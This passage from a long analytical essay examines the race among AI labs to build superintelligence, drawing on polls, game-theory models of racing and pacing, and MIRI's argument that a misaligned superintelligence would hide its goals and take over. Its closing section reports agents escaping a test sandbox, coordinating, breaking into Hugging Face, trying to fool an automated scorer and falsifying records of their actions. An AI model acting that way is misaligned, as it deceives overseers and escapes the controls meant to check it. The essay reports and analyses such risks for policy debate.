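The selfish developer in the example above would stop once the risk passed 9%. Hubinger puts the risk above 10% but continues his work. A bigger fortune would raise the risk the developer would accept, but lab staff mostly give other reasons for continuing.

Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, named two of them in a personal post: commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He also said that more senior employees tend to be more worried. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic calls its work on a technology it considers dangerous "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier. According to Nolan, executives at both companies also hope that stronger models will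 work out how to make later ones safe.

The argument about competitors could persuade someone who cares about all eight billion lives. Suppose a researcher believes that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if her careful lab stays in the race and 12% if it drops out. By her estimate, staying lowers the risk by two percentage points, which saves 160 million lives in expectation. She can believe that the journey is very dangerous and that letting go of the wheel would make it worse. So teaching developers to care about everyone else would correct an ordinary externality, but it might not make them stop.

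Her reasoning depends on the others carrying on without her and on her lab being safer than they are. Staff at every lab have an incentive to believe both. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but he thought that pressure to race would eventually make people cut corners. He also said there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pressing ahead. If that is right, the 12% in the example is inflated, and the case for staying is weaker than it looks to the lab's staff.

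### Who is "we"?

A few days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed slowing AI development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who often dissects manifestos by technology executives, objected to Amodei's "we". He asked who would do the pacing and whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

Karpf thinks Amodei is probably sincere. He agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell its shares, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf thinks the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise them if they got in its way.

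Karpf is particularly sceptical of Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside the labs. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replied that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so evaluators would either need similar salaries from funders invested in the company or earn a fraction of what the staff beside them earned and end up applying to join them. He expected the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron.

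Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. Anthropic did have a veto over METR's October review, but it let METR publish the criticism unchanged. Karpf also overstates his case when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In the same passage, he reports that Amodei wants the government to make Anthropic's testing practices compulsory for everyone, and a compulsory rule is not self-regulation, even if a company drafted it. Karpf's objection to letting that company draft the rule is stronger.

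Bengio's "we" raises the same question. "We are driving too fast" spreads responsibility over billions of people who have never trained a model and makes the few who have harder to identify. Coxon similarly objected that private companies should not be deciding on their own whether to build this kind of AI.

There is still a reason for a common rule. People who don't own cars can be run over, and they have at least as good a claim to a speed limit as car owners. If AI developers collect most of the reward and control the speed while everyone shares the danger, everyone else has a stronger case for limiting them. For the rule to meet Karpf's objection, someone other than the labs would have to write and enforce it. Whoever writes it would also need to consider the people harmed by waiting, such as patients who die before a cure arrives, because they didn't choose the delay either.

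### What the passengers say they want

The newest survey specifically about superintelligence is by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, which questioned 1,000 registered US voters in late September 2026. The survey described superintelligent AI as "smarter than humans at nearly everything" and gave scientific research, strategy and persuasion as examples. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it, though the other 42% were not necessarily in favour, and that 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. A random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three points, so the majority against building it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

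Harsher wording in a poll question tends to produce larger majorities. Common Dreams reports a September survey by Data for Progress in which 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently, with 25% opposed. The bill describes superintelligence as able to outthink people and resist being shut down, which few voters would want. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, support for oversight of AI ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the question's wording.

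Surveys about the pace of AI development give similar results, and they don't ask people to imagine a superintelligence. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) is the most careful of them. It surveyed 2,140 adults from a randomly selected panel, with a margin of error of 2.9 points, and found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but 54% of Republicans also said it was too fast.

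American public opinion fits Bengio's request for more caution better than Krueger's call to stop now. When a Quinnipiac University poll offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% of respondents chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The poll covered only Americans, who make up about 4% of the people in the car.

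## If nobody wants to crash, why does nobody brake?

A driver on Bengio's mountain road who decides she is going too fast can slow down, and the danger falls at once. A lab that decides the same controls only part of the danger. If Anthropic halved its pace, its American and Chinese rivals could keep going at theirs, and a catastrophe at any one of them would kill Anthropic's staff along with everyone else. If Anthropic slowed down alone, it would lose its lead without making anyone much safer.

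Bengio knows this and blames competition for the speed, so the criticism weakens his analogy more than his argument. What would make the labs slow down depends on how their risks and rewards combine. Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what other people choose. They have worked on such problems since the Cold War, and one of their standard examples is about driving.

### Two cars on a white line

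In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959), the philosopher Bertrand Russell compared the nuclear policies of East and West to a sport he had heard that reckless young drivers played. Two of them drive toward each other at high speed from opposite ends of a long, straight road, each keeping the wheels on one side of the car on the center line. The one who swerves first is the "chicken" and loses face. If neither swerves, both die. Russell pointed out that the drivers risked only their own lives, while the statesmen also risked the lives of hundreds of millions of other people.

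In game theory's version of chicken, each player wants to keep going if the other yields and to yield if the other keeps going, so a player can win by becoming unable to yield. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, in *On Escalation* (1965), imagined a driver who gets in drunk, wearing dark glasses, and throws the steering wheel out of the window at full speed. An opponent who sees this has to swerve. If the opponent isn't looking, or has thrown out his own wheel, they both die. The economist Thomas Schelling had already set out the general principle in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which is that visibly giving up an option commits you and forces the other side to adapt. A lab can do this in a small way by borrowing heavily to build data centres and promising investors that it will be first, because slowing down then costs it more and its rivals know it.

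Chicken fits the AI race poorly in one respect. The drivers are safe as long as one of them swerves, but a lab that races alone could still cause a catastrophe, and two labs could both race and avoid one by luck. Schelling's brink is a closer analogy because he described it as a curved slope that gets steeper toward the drop, where anyone who goes near might slip. A model of the AI race therefore needs a separate probability of catastrophe for each combination of the labs' choices.

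### One pair of labs, three games

Suppose two labs must each either race or slow down. The numbers here are invented. If one lab wins alone, it gets 10 and the other gets −2. If both slow down and share the market, each gets 6. If both race and share it, each gets 4, because they have spent so much on competing. If there is a crash, each gets −100. When both slow down and the chance of a crash is 1%, each lab's expected payoff is 0.99 × 6 − 0.01 × 100 = 4.94. The other expected payoffs are calculated the same way.

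| Crash chance if none, one or both race | Both slow | It races alone | It slows, rival races | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 8%, 10% | 4.94 | 1.20 | −9.84 | −6.40 | Stag hunt |
| 1%, 3%, 10% | 4.94 | 6.70 | −4.94 | −6.40 | Chicken |
| 1%, 3%, 4% | 4.94 | 6.70 | −4.94 | −0.16 | Prisoner's dilemma |

The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but who may leave to chase a hare. Here, each lab does better to slow if its rival slows (4.94 against 1.20) and to race if its rival races (−6.40 against −9.84). Both could slow down for good, with neither wanting to race, or both could race because each expects the other to. In chicken, a lab wants to do the opposite of its rival, so one races and the other gives way. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better for a lab whatever its rival does, so both end up with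 −0.16 when they could have had 4.94 each.

The chance of a crash when both labs race is 10% in both the stag hunt and chicken. But a lab deciding whether to race weighs the risk that its own racing adds, and the total hardly matters. If its rival is racing, a lab in either game will accept between five and six extra percentage points of risk to avoid being beaten. Joining in adds two points in the stag hunt, so the lab should race, and seven in chicken, so it should slow down.

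This remains true even when the total risk is very high. Suppose that the rival's racing alone made a crash 50% likely, and that a second racer would raise this to 52%. Slowing down would be worth −51 to a lab and racing about −50.1, so the lab would still have a slight reason to race, even though the race would more likely than not kill everyone. A better estimate of the total danger might therefore not change what labs do, unless it also changed how much risk each lab thinks it adds or convinced them that the others would stop.

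If a lab credibly promises to slow down, its rival's best response also depends on the game. The rival should slow down too in the stag hunt, but race in chicken or the prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's critics complained when the company dropped its earlier promise to slow or stop on its own. That promise could have reassured rivals or given them a chance to overtake, depending on which game they thought they were in.

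### Which game are the labs playing?

Stuart Russell has described the race as a prisoner's dilemma, which is the usual view. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship to chicken, and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the prisoner's dilemma as central to the case for racing but rejects it because people may overestimate the rewards and because racing makes opponents more likely to race.

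A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, gives a simple test. Suppose everyone gets 0 if nobody builds superintelligence. A side that builds it alone gains W if the system turns out to be aligned and loses D if it doesn't, which happens with probability p. That side prefers to hold back, provided its rival does, when p × D is greater than (1 − p) × W. The tipping point is therefore

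p = W ÷ (W + D)

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of doom is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose the race, because if neither side races, neither loses. One reader replied that for an individual leader, superintelligence might be the difference between dying of old age and living more or less for ever. That would make W, the value of winning, enormous, and so raise the chance of doom needed to change the game.

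Other payoffs also change the risk threshold substantially. In the game analysed in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player who develops AI unsafely against a safe opponent can score about twice what two safe players get, and a disaster only reduces the reckless player's score to zero. Two safe players have a reason to stay safe only if the risk of disaster exceeds about 52%, while two reckless players have a reason to stay reckless until it reaches 92%.

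The LessWrong post assumes that only the winner's AI can cause doom, so a second racer adds no danger. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, makes that assumption the crux. He imagines two parties who can each press a button to start recursive self-improvement. Pressing it brings a benefit of 1 to the one who presses and an expected damage of r to both. If the damage adds up, two presses cost each side 2r, and the result depends on r:

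- At r = ¼, both sides are better off if both press.
- At r = ¾, pressing always pays, but both end up with −½ when they could have had 0, which is a prisoner's dilemma.
- At r = 1½, pressing hurts the one who presses, and nobody should do it.

Now suppose that a second self-improving AI adds no risk to the first, because such AI either always ends in disaster or never does. At r = 1½ the game becomes a stag hunt, and in this version no value of r produces a prisoner's dilemma. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours who like candles and share a duplex that may be made of extremely flammable materials. Neither would light a candle if the other didn't, but once one has, the house will burn down or survive regardless, so the other might as well enjoy the candlelight too. He suspects that people could drift into this situation by habit, if they used to light tiny, harmless candles and carried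 on when the shop had only huge ones left.

He thinks the truth probably lies somewhere between the two versions, and where it lies should depend on the kind of danger. If the main problem is that nobody knows how to align superintelligence, the labs' risks largely overlap, because they use nearly the same methods and if one failed, the others probably would too. This suggests a stag hunt. If the main problem is separate accidents at separate companies, the risks add up, and a prisoner's dilemma is more likely. If two evenly matched labs push each other to skip tests that either would have run alone, the second racer adds more danger than the first, as in chicken.

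Katja Grace, who has surveyed hundreds of AI researchers about these risks, offered an analogy in Time in 2023 that shows the shared danger better than a car does. A crowd is standing on thin ice, with great riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but each person controls only their own steps. One of them reasons that although sprinting might break the ice and drown them all, "I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob", and Bob might go for it.

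Grace argued that going slowly might be the best move even for selfish reasons. In an ordinary arms race somebody can get ahead and win, but here the winner may be the AI itself. She wrote that the answer depends on factors including how much safety a slower pace adds, how much worse it is to come second, how much each extra racer raises the danger, and how the others respond. These are much the same quantities as in the two-lab model, and nobody has measured them. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace admits that her point is hard to get across because the companies are so obviously racing, though that doesn't show that racing is in their interest.

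In her ice analogy, the far side holds enough riches for everyone who waits. A lab or government that expects the winner to take nearly everything will see it differently. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes such a prize and concludes that the size of the catastrophe has no bearing on whether a player waits. It describes a "suicide region" in which both sides deploy early even though they expect to lose by doing so, and this region grows as the risk grows. Its explanation is that waiting is worth little to anyone who could lose everything to a rival in the meantime. Sceptics of racing therefore need to show that the prize would be shared or worthless, or that rivals can trust one another to wait.

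### More racers and better-informed racers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of the race. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. A disaster then follows with probability 1 − s, using the winner's s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

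Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. In exchange, it adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The two sides balance when

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at complete safety, if that figure comes to more than 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is 1:

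| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

With five teams, halving the enmity in the top row would cut the risk from 60% to 20%. Surprisingly, information raises the risk. A team that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, while a team that knows nothing can only plan for the average case. Adding teams doesn't always raise the risk. When each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, only weak teams cut corners, and adding teams makes a weak winner less likely.

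Newer models mostly agree that more competitors make the race more dangerous. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. They also show that when an industry with fixed resources splits into more firms, it moves money from safety to speed.

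Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the size of a similar effect. His model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs cross this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed one rule, chosen to maximise their combined payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%. With two racing labs the chance is 53%, and with four or five it is 81%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario, so the comparisons between cases are more informative than the absolute figures. When he assumes a 25% risk at full speed instead, the common rule still brings it below 4%.

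Gan also separates two reasons for going too fast. The first is that each lab ignores the harm that its speed does to the others. The second is that the labs are fighting over a prize, so a month's head start for one lab puts its rivals a month behind and the industry as a whole gains nothing. At full speed, a racing lab will accept another month's delay only if it removes 33 times as much risk as the labs would require if they decided together. The fight for the prize accounts for about nine-tenths of that requirement. In the version that starts from 25%, Gan attributes less than half of the extra risk to the fight for the prize. His remedy for both problems is for every lab to publish each discovery immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace that suited them jointly. He concedes that real labs publish late, keep some work private and have foreign rivals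 who would read everything.

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and never see what the others do next. Real labs watch one another for years, and what they learn can help. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger begins when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome from an even start. If it is moderate, either racing or pacing can be stable, and if it is high, only pacing is. Faster safety research and more patient firms also favour pacing.

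In one of their examples, the leader has to decide whether to slow down and let its rival catch up. If the rival will then keep to a safe pace too, slowing down is the leader's best choice. If the rival never stops racing, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing is worth 0.3448. The difference is only 1.5%, but a profit-maximising firm would still choose to race.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm can work on a hidden model for months, it can build a lead before anyone responds, and the longer the delay, the more tempting this becomes. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the labs could shorten the delay. Their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), covers firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. With too little trust between the firms, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, they might stop at once or race to ruin, and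 with a great deal of trust, such a race becomes very unlikely.

These results are compatible with the earlier one. If two teams have no understanding between them, knowing how close the other is tempts each to cut corners. Once they reach an understanding, each needs to know that the other is keeping to it.

### If the careful lab slows, does the careless one win?

The most common objection to slowing down is that somebody worse will take the lead. Fudenberg and Koh trace versions of it to the investor Marc Andreessen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen. The feared rival is usually China, though it can be a less scrupulous American company. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to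 China". The think tank pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment, shortly after a public call for a ban.

This is a fairly strong argument against slowing down alone. When one of the three labs in Gan's model cuts its research to the level a common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. The rivals in this model are no more careless than the lab that slows.

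The two-lab model can also include a careless rival. In this version, the numbers are the stag hunt's, except that the careful lab shares the belief of the researcher who stayed at her careful lab, that a crash is 12% likely if only the careless lab races and 10% likely if both do. If the careless lab races, the careful lab gets about −13.8 by slowing down and −6.4 by racing, so it has an even stronger reason to race than before. But if the careless lab slows down, the careful lab still prefers to slow down too, because it gets 4.94 that way and only 1.20 by racing. The rival's carelessness is therefore no reason to turn down a deal, and if anything should make the careful lab more eager for one.

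Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make the case for a deal between the United States and China. They accept, for the sake of argument, what supporters of an American crash programme believe, which is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They then argue that the same belief makes the race self-defeating, for three reasons:

- A rival with nuclear weapons would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before it was finished. If spies kept the rival informed enough to keep up, there would be no lead to win.
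- AI that could overpower any army would also be a mortal threat to the country that lost control of it. To give such an advantage, it would have to improve extremely fast, which is when control is hardest.
- Even under control, it would give a handful of people overwhelming power at home, and an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

If all this is right, nobody gains much from winning, and the race is a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. A state would break an agreement only if it thought the other side was breaking it. Inspectors would therefore only need to be good enough to keep each side reasonably confident that the other is complying. Katzke and Futerman also expect projects on this scale to be hard to hide.

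Even an imperfect agreement could change a country's decision, as one of their examples shows. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it goes ahead, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If it regards a Chinese victory as no better than extinction, it will go ahead, because that is the smaller risk. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it to below 10% would reverse the decision, even though China might still cheat.

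The worse it is to be betrayed, the more confident a state must be that its rival will cooperate before it should cooperate too. With the payoffs that Katzke and Futerman use to illustrate their dilemma, a state should cooperate if it thinks the other is more than 11% likely to do the same. In the two-lab stag hunt the figure is 48%, and it would rise to 96% if being beaten were as bad as a crash, at −100. Katzke and Futerman's premise about military advantage supports a higher figure, since a state that cooperated and lost would be at its rival's mercy. They can answer that a race between two nuclear powers would be nearly as bad as losing one, which would lower the figure. But that answer assumes that the dangers of war and of losing control are both large, and they take no position on the danger of losing control.

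Roussel and colleagues examine when a pause would serve each state's own interests. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. If both states fear catastrophe enough, they pause even without trusting each other. If they fear it somewhat less, they pause only if each trusts the other, and in some cases the leader pauses while the laggard tries to overtake. If they fear it less than they fear losing, both race. This is most likely when the two are nearly level, which is worrying if Bengio is right that American and Chinese systems are only six to twelve months apart.

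Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. But they concede that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium, and they hope governments will come to see the danger as greater.

Those perceptions could also prevent a deal that the real risks would justify, even if only one lab is too confident. Suppose one lab believes the crash chances from the stag hunt (1%, 8% and 10%), while a second believes those from the prisoner's dilemma (1%, 3% and 4%). The second lab will race whatever the first does. The first would prefer to slow down if the second did too, but it can see that the second won't, so it also races.

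Assurances won't help against such a competitor, but a penalty would. By the optimist's own estimates, a penalty for racing of more than about 4.8 units, roughly half the prize for winning alone, would make slowing down the better choice whatever its rival did. Congress could impose such a penalty on American labs. Nobody can impose one on both the American and Chinese governments, so an agreement between them would have to rest on each government's fear of the crash and its confidence that the other shares that fear.

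## Is the danger like a crash or a cliff?

An agreement based on fear of a crash will last only while both sides believe the danger is real. Drivers on a mountain road don't doubt that the cliff exists. It doesn't move, and a driver who goes over it knows at once. AI researchers disagree about whether superintelligence is possible, and those who think it is disagree about what a catastrophe would look like. Some of these differences weaken the case for slowing down, but several strengthen it.

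### Is there a cliff at all?

The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport (2026) thinks the labs are racing toward something imaginary. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or whether one is possible. If it is, he thinks the labs are many technical innovations away from it, and that making language models bigger will not be nearly enough. The labs hope their models will work out the rest by improving themselves, an idea Newport dismisses as a trope futurists have repeated since the 1960s.

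The claim that nobody knows how to build superintelligence is less reassuring than the same claim would be about a bomb, because engineers train an AI model first and find out afterwards what it can do. Newport is also too quick to dismiss self-improvement. METR found that AI was probably already speeding up Anthropic's research, which suggests that self-improvement has begun, though it doesn't prove that it will end in superintelligence.

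Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also computer scientists, accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they expect no cliff because they think society will absorb the technology slowly. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity. Electric motors hardly affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked before they gained much. Similarly, 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of practice on real roads had to be reasonably safe.

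In the analogy, the labs are revving the engine while the wheels turn slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benefits and risks come mainly from using AI, so the speed of lab research has little direct effect on either. If they are right, a speed limit on the labs would restrict the wrong thing, and people would have decades to adapt.

This is a good argument about jobs but a poor one about attacks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. An AI system that attacked on its own initiative wouldn't have to wait either. Kapoor and Narayanan's answer is resilience, which means strengthening hospitals, power grids and software to withstand attacks from any source. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*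 raises a further problem, that effects may arrive gradually only at first.

Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in *The Problem* that the cliff is real. The argument has four steps, and the sceptics object to each.

The first step in the argument is that AI will not stop at human ability. Within a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding computing power to a machine is easier than evolving a larger brain. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that games are misleading because they reward rapid calculation, which matters little in most real work. In election forecasting, for example, much of the remaining error comes from chance, which no amount of intelligence would remove. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, argues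 in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that improvement always levels off. He imagines cutting the time a browser takes to fetch a page from ten seconds to one, and then to a tenth, and notes that it can never fetch the page before you ask. That's true, but his browser becomes a hundred times faster before it nears the limit. MIRI's argument requires only that any ceiling be well above human ability.

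MIRI then argues that a superintelligent system would pursue goals persistently. Long projects run into obstacles, so a system that can finish them has to keep finding ways around those obstacles, as a chess program does when its opponent spoils a plan. This requires no feelings or human-like desires. Kaplan objects that computers have no intentions beyond their instructions, and that a superintelligent one would wait for input. But people will give it input, and the labs are building agents that keep working on their own once given a task.

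The two sides disagree most sharply about the third step, that the goals will probably be wrong. Training rewards behaviour, and developers have no reliable way to check which goal produced it. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but they ended up wanting other things, such as junk food. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that organisations hand over power gradually. If someone told a robot to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before it controlled anything important. They regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that AI can help to solve. MIRI thinks good behaviour in small jobs reveals little about what a system would do once it could take over, because hiding its goals until then is an obvious strategy. Neither side can settle this with evidence from today's models. But the METR reviewers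 doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, which suggests that the engineering problem remains unsolved.

Finally, MIRI argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without people who might switch the system off or build a rival. A machine that thought 10,000 times faster than a person would do about 200 years of thinking every week. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest denying systems that much power by restricting what each one can reach and installing circuit breakers that halt it when something goes wrong. MIRI replies that people build AI to change the world and will give it the access it needs to do so.

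MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments step in soon. For four steps to have a combined probability of 90%, each must be about 97% likely, given the ones before it. That is a lot of confidence to have in any of these arguments. Someone who gave each step a 50% chance would put the risk at about 6%. She could reasonably reject MIRI's conclusion and still think the risk is too high to expose her children to.

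The philosopher William MacAskill and his critics have argued over much the same gap. *A Reply to MacAskill on “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* argues that it is hard to be more than 90% sure that a race to superintelligence would go well, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill answered that Yudkowsky and Soares were not arguing for 10%, and that he knew of nobody who put the risk at 10% and also thought that only a worldwide moratorium could reduce it. Doubts about the cliff therefore weaken the case for a ban more than the case for slowing down. A much smaller probability of ruin could justify slowing down, though not one as small as Newport's, which seems to be close to zero.

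Even so, Newport wants somebody to restrain the labs. He thinks that people who believe they are building the most powerful technology in history care less about the damage they do on the way. He also thinks other kinds of AI research could continue if OpenAI and Anthropic were slowed. Narayanan and Kapoor are more worried about the restrictions. They think rules that confine powerful AI to a few companies would leave everyone relying on the same few models, with the same weaknesses, and would concentrate the power they most fear people will abuse.

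### Does the cliff stay where it is?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he has long thought that the size of the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments choose to do. In his view, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He disagrees with people who imagined that building AI was like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed probability of disaster. His view implies that the danger is unlike a cliff, which is in the same place however carefully anyone drives.

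The case for slowing down is stronger if the danger can be reduced than if it is fixed, even though developers could also reduce it by building AI better instead of later. If the chance of disaster were 10% whatever anyone did, waiting ten years would give people ten more years of life, followed by the same 10% chance. If each year of safety research removed a tenth of the remaining risk, the same wait would bring it down to about 3.5%. Amodei similarly wants developers to slow down as well as steer on what he calls "this most treacherous stretch of the journey", and he has drafted principles for a law to that effect. He still opposes a pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build superintelligence first.

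MIRI expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, whether a company, an army or a democracy builds it. It believes that safe methods exist in principle but could take several generations of researchers to find, so it doesn't expect the danger to fall soon. MIRI and Amodei therefore disagree largely about how fast safety research can reduce the risk. A delay of a year or two could matter a great deal if Amodei is right, but would hardly matter if MIRI is right.

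Amodei has a stake in the answer because he founded Anthropic on the theory that a careful lab could lower the risk for everybody. That theory is wrong if care makes no difference. The evidence for it is somewhat weak, since Jurkovic and colleagues attributed the low risk in July mainly to the limited abilities of Anthropic's models.

### A loss with no moment of impact

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues including Krueger, describes a catastrophe that might not happen on any particular date. It starts by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. Voting and consumer choice are part of the paper's answer, but a bigger part is that economies and governments need people. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, so firms must hire people and sell to them. States need taxpayers, officials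 and soldiers, and even a dictator has to worry that the soldiers will refuse an order.

If AI did most of this work better and more cheaply, that need would disappear. The paper compares the result to states that live on oil revenue, which can neglect their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, as firms and countries that kept people in charge lost ground to those that didn't.

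The obvious remedies could also backfire. If a government taxed the AI companies and paid everyone an income, people might live well, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues think the economy could boom throughout, which would make people's loss of influence harder to notice. People might stay rich and lose only their say over what happens, but in the worst case they couldn't afford food or energy, because AI systems would make more profitable use of the land and power.

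Imagine a driver heading into a desert with no petrol stations. Nothing happens when the needle drops below half, but from then on she can't get home. A driver who brakes only when she sees an obstacle would never brake on this road. Gradual disempowerment therefore strengthens the case for acting early, and a slower pace would give people longer to change their laws and institutions. But a speed limit on frontier labs would help less against this danger than against a sudden one, because firms could go on replacing people with models that already exist. Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking how much influence people have left, for instance by measuring what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make, and trying to stop AI from accumulating too much influence.

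A slow catastrophe also leaves more time to notice it and change course. *Gradual Disempowerment* anticipates this objection and replies that companies that profit from replacing people will use their money to influence voters and governments. That is plausible, since companies already do this, but the paper describes mechanisms without estimating their strength. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios combine people's gradual loss of power with uninterrupted progress in AI. A deliberate slowdown would interrupt that progress. Narayanan and Kapoor take the social damage very seriously, ranking inequality and the erosion of democracy above rogue AI, but they doubt that such harms would end humanity.

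The slow and sudden versions can also combine. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes many small disruptions that weaken society until one critical event sets off a catastrophe. Similarly, a driver with worn tyres can go months without trouble and then skid off the road on a wet bend where good tyres would have gripped.

### A car that fools its driver

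Unlike a car, which has no aims, an AI system sometimes tries to deceive the people in control of it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when many of them got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack for METR and Redwood Research, described the findings in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found ways to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack. Most were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Some gave up their own chance of passing to help the group, and some experimented with falsifying records of their actions.

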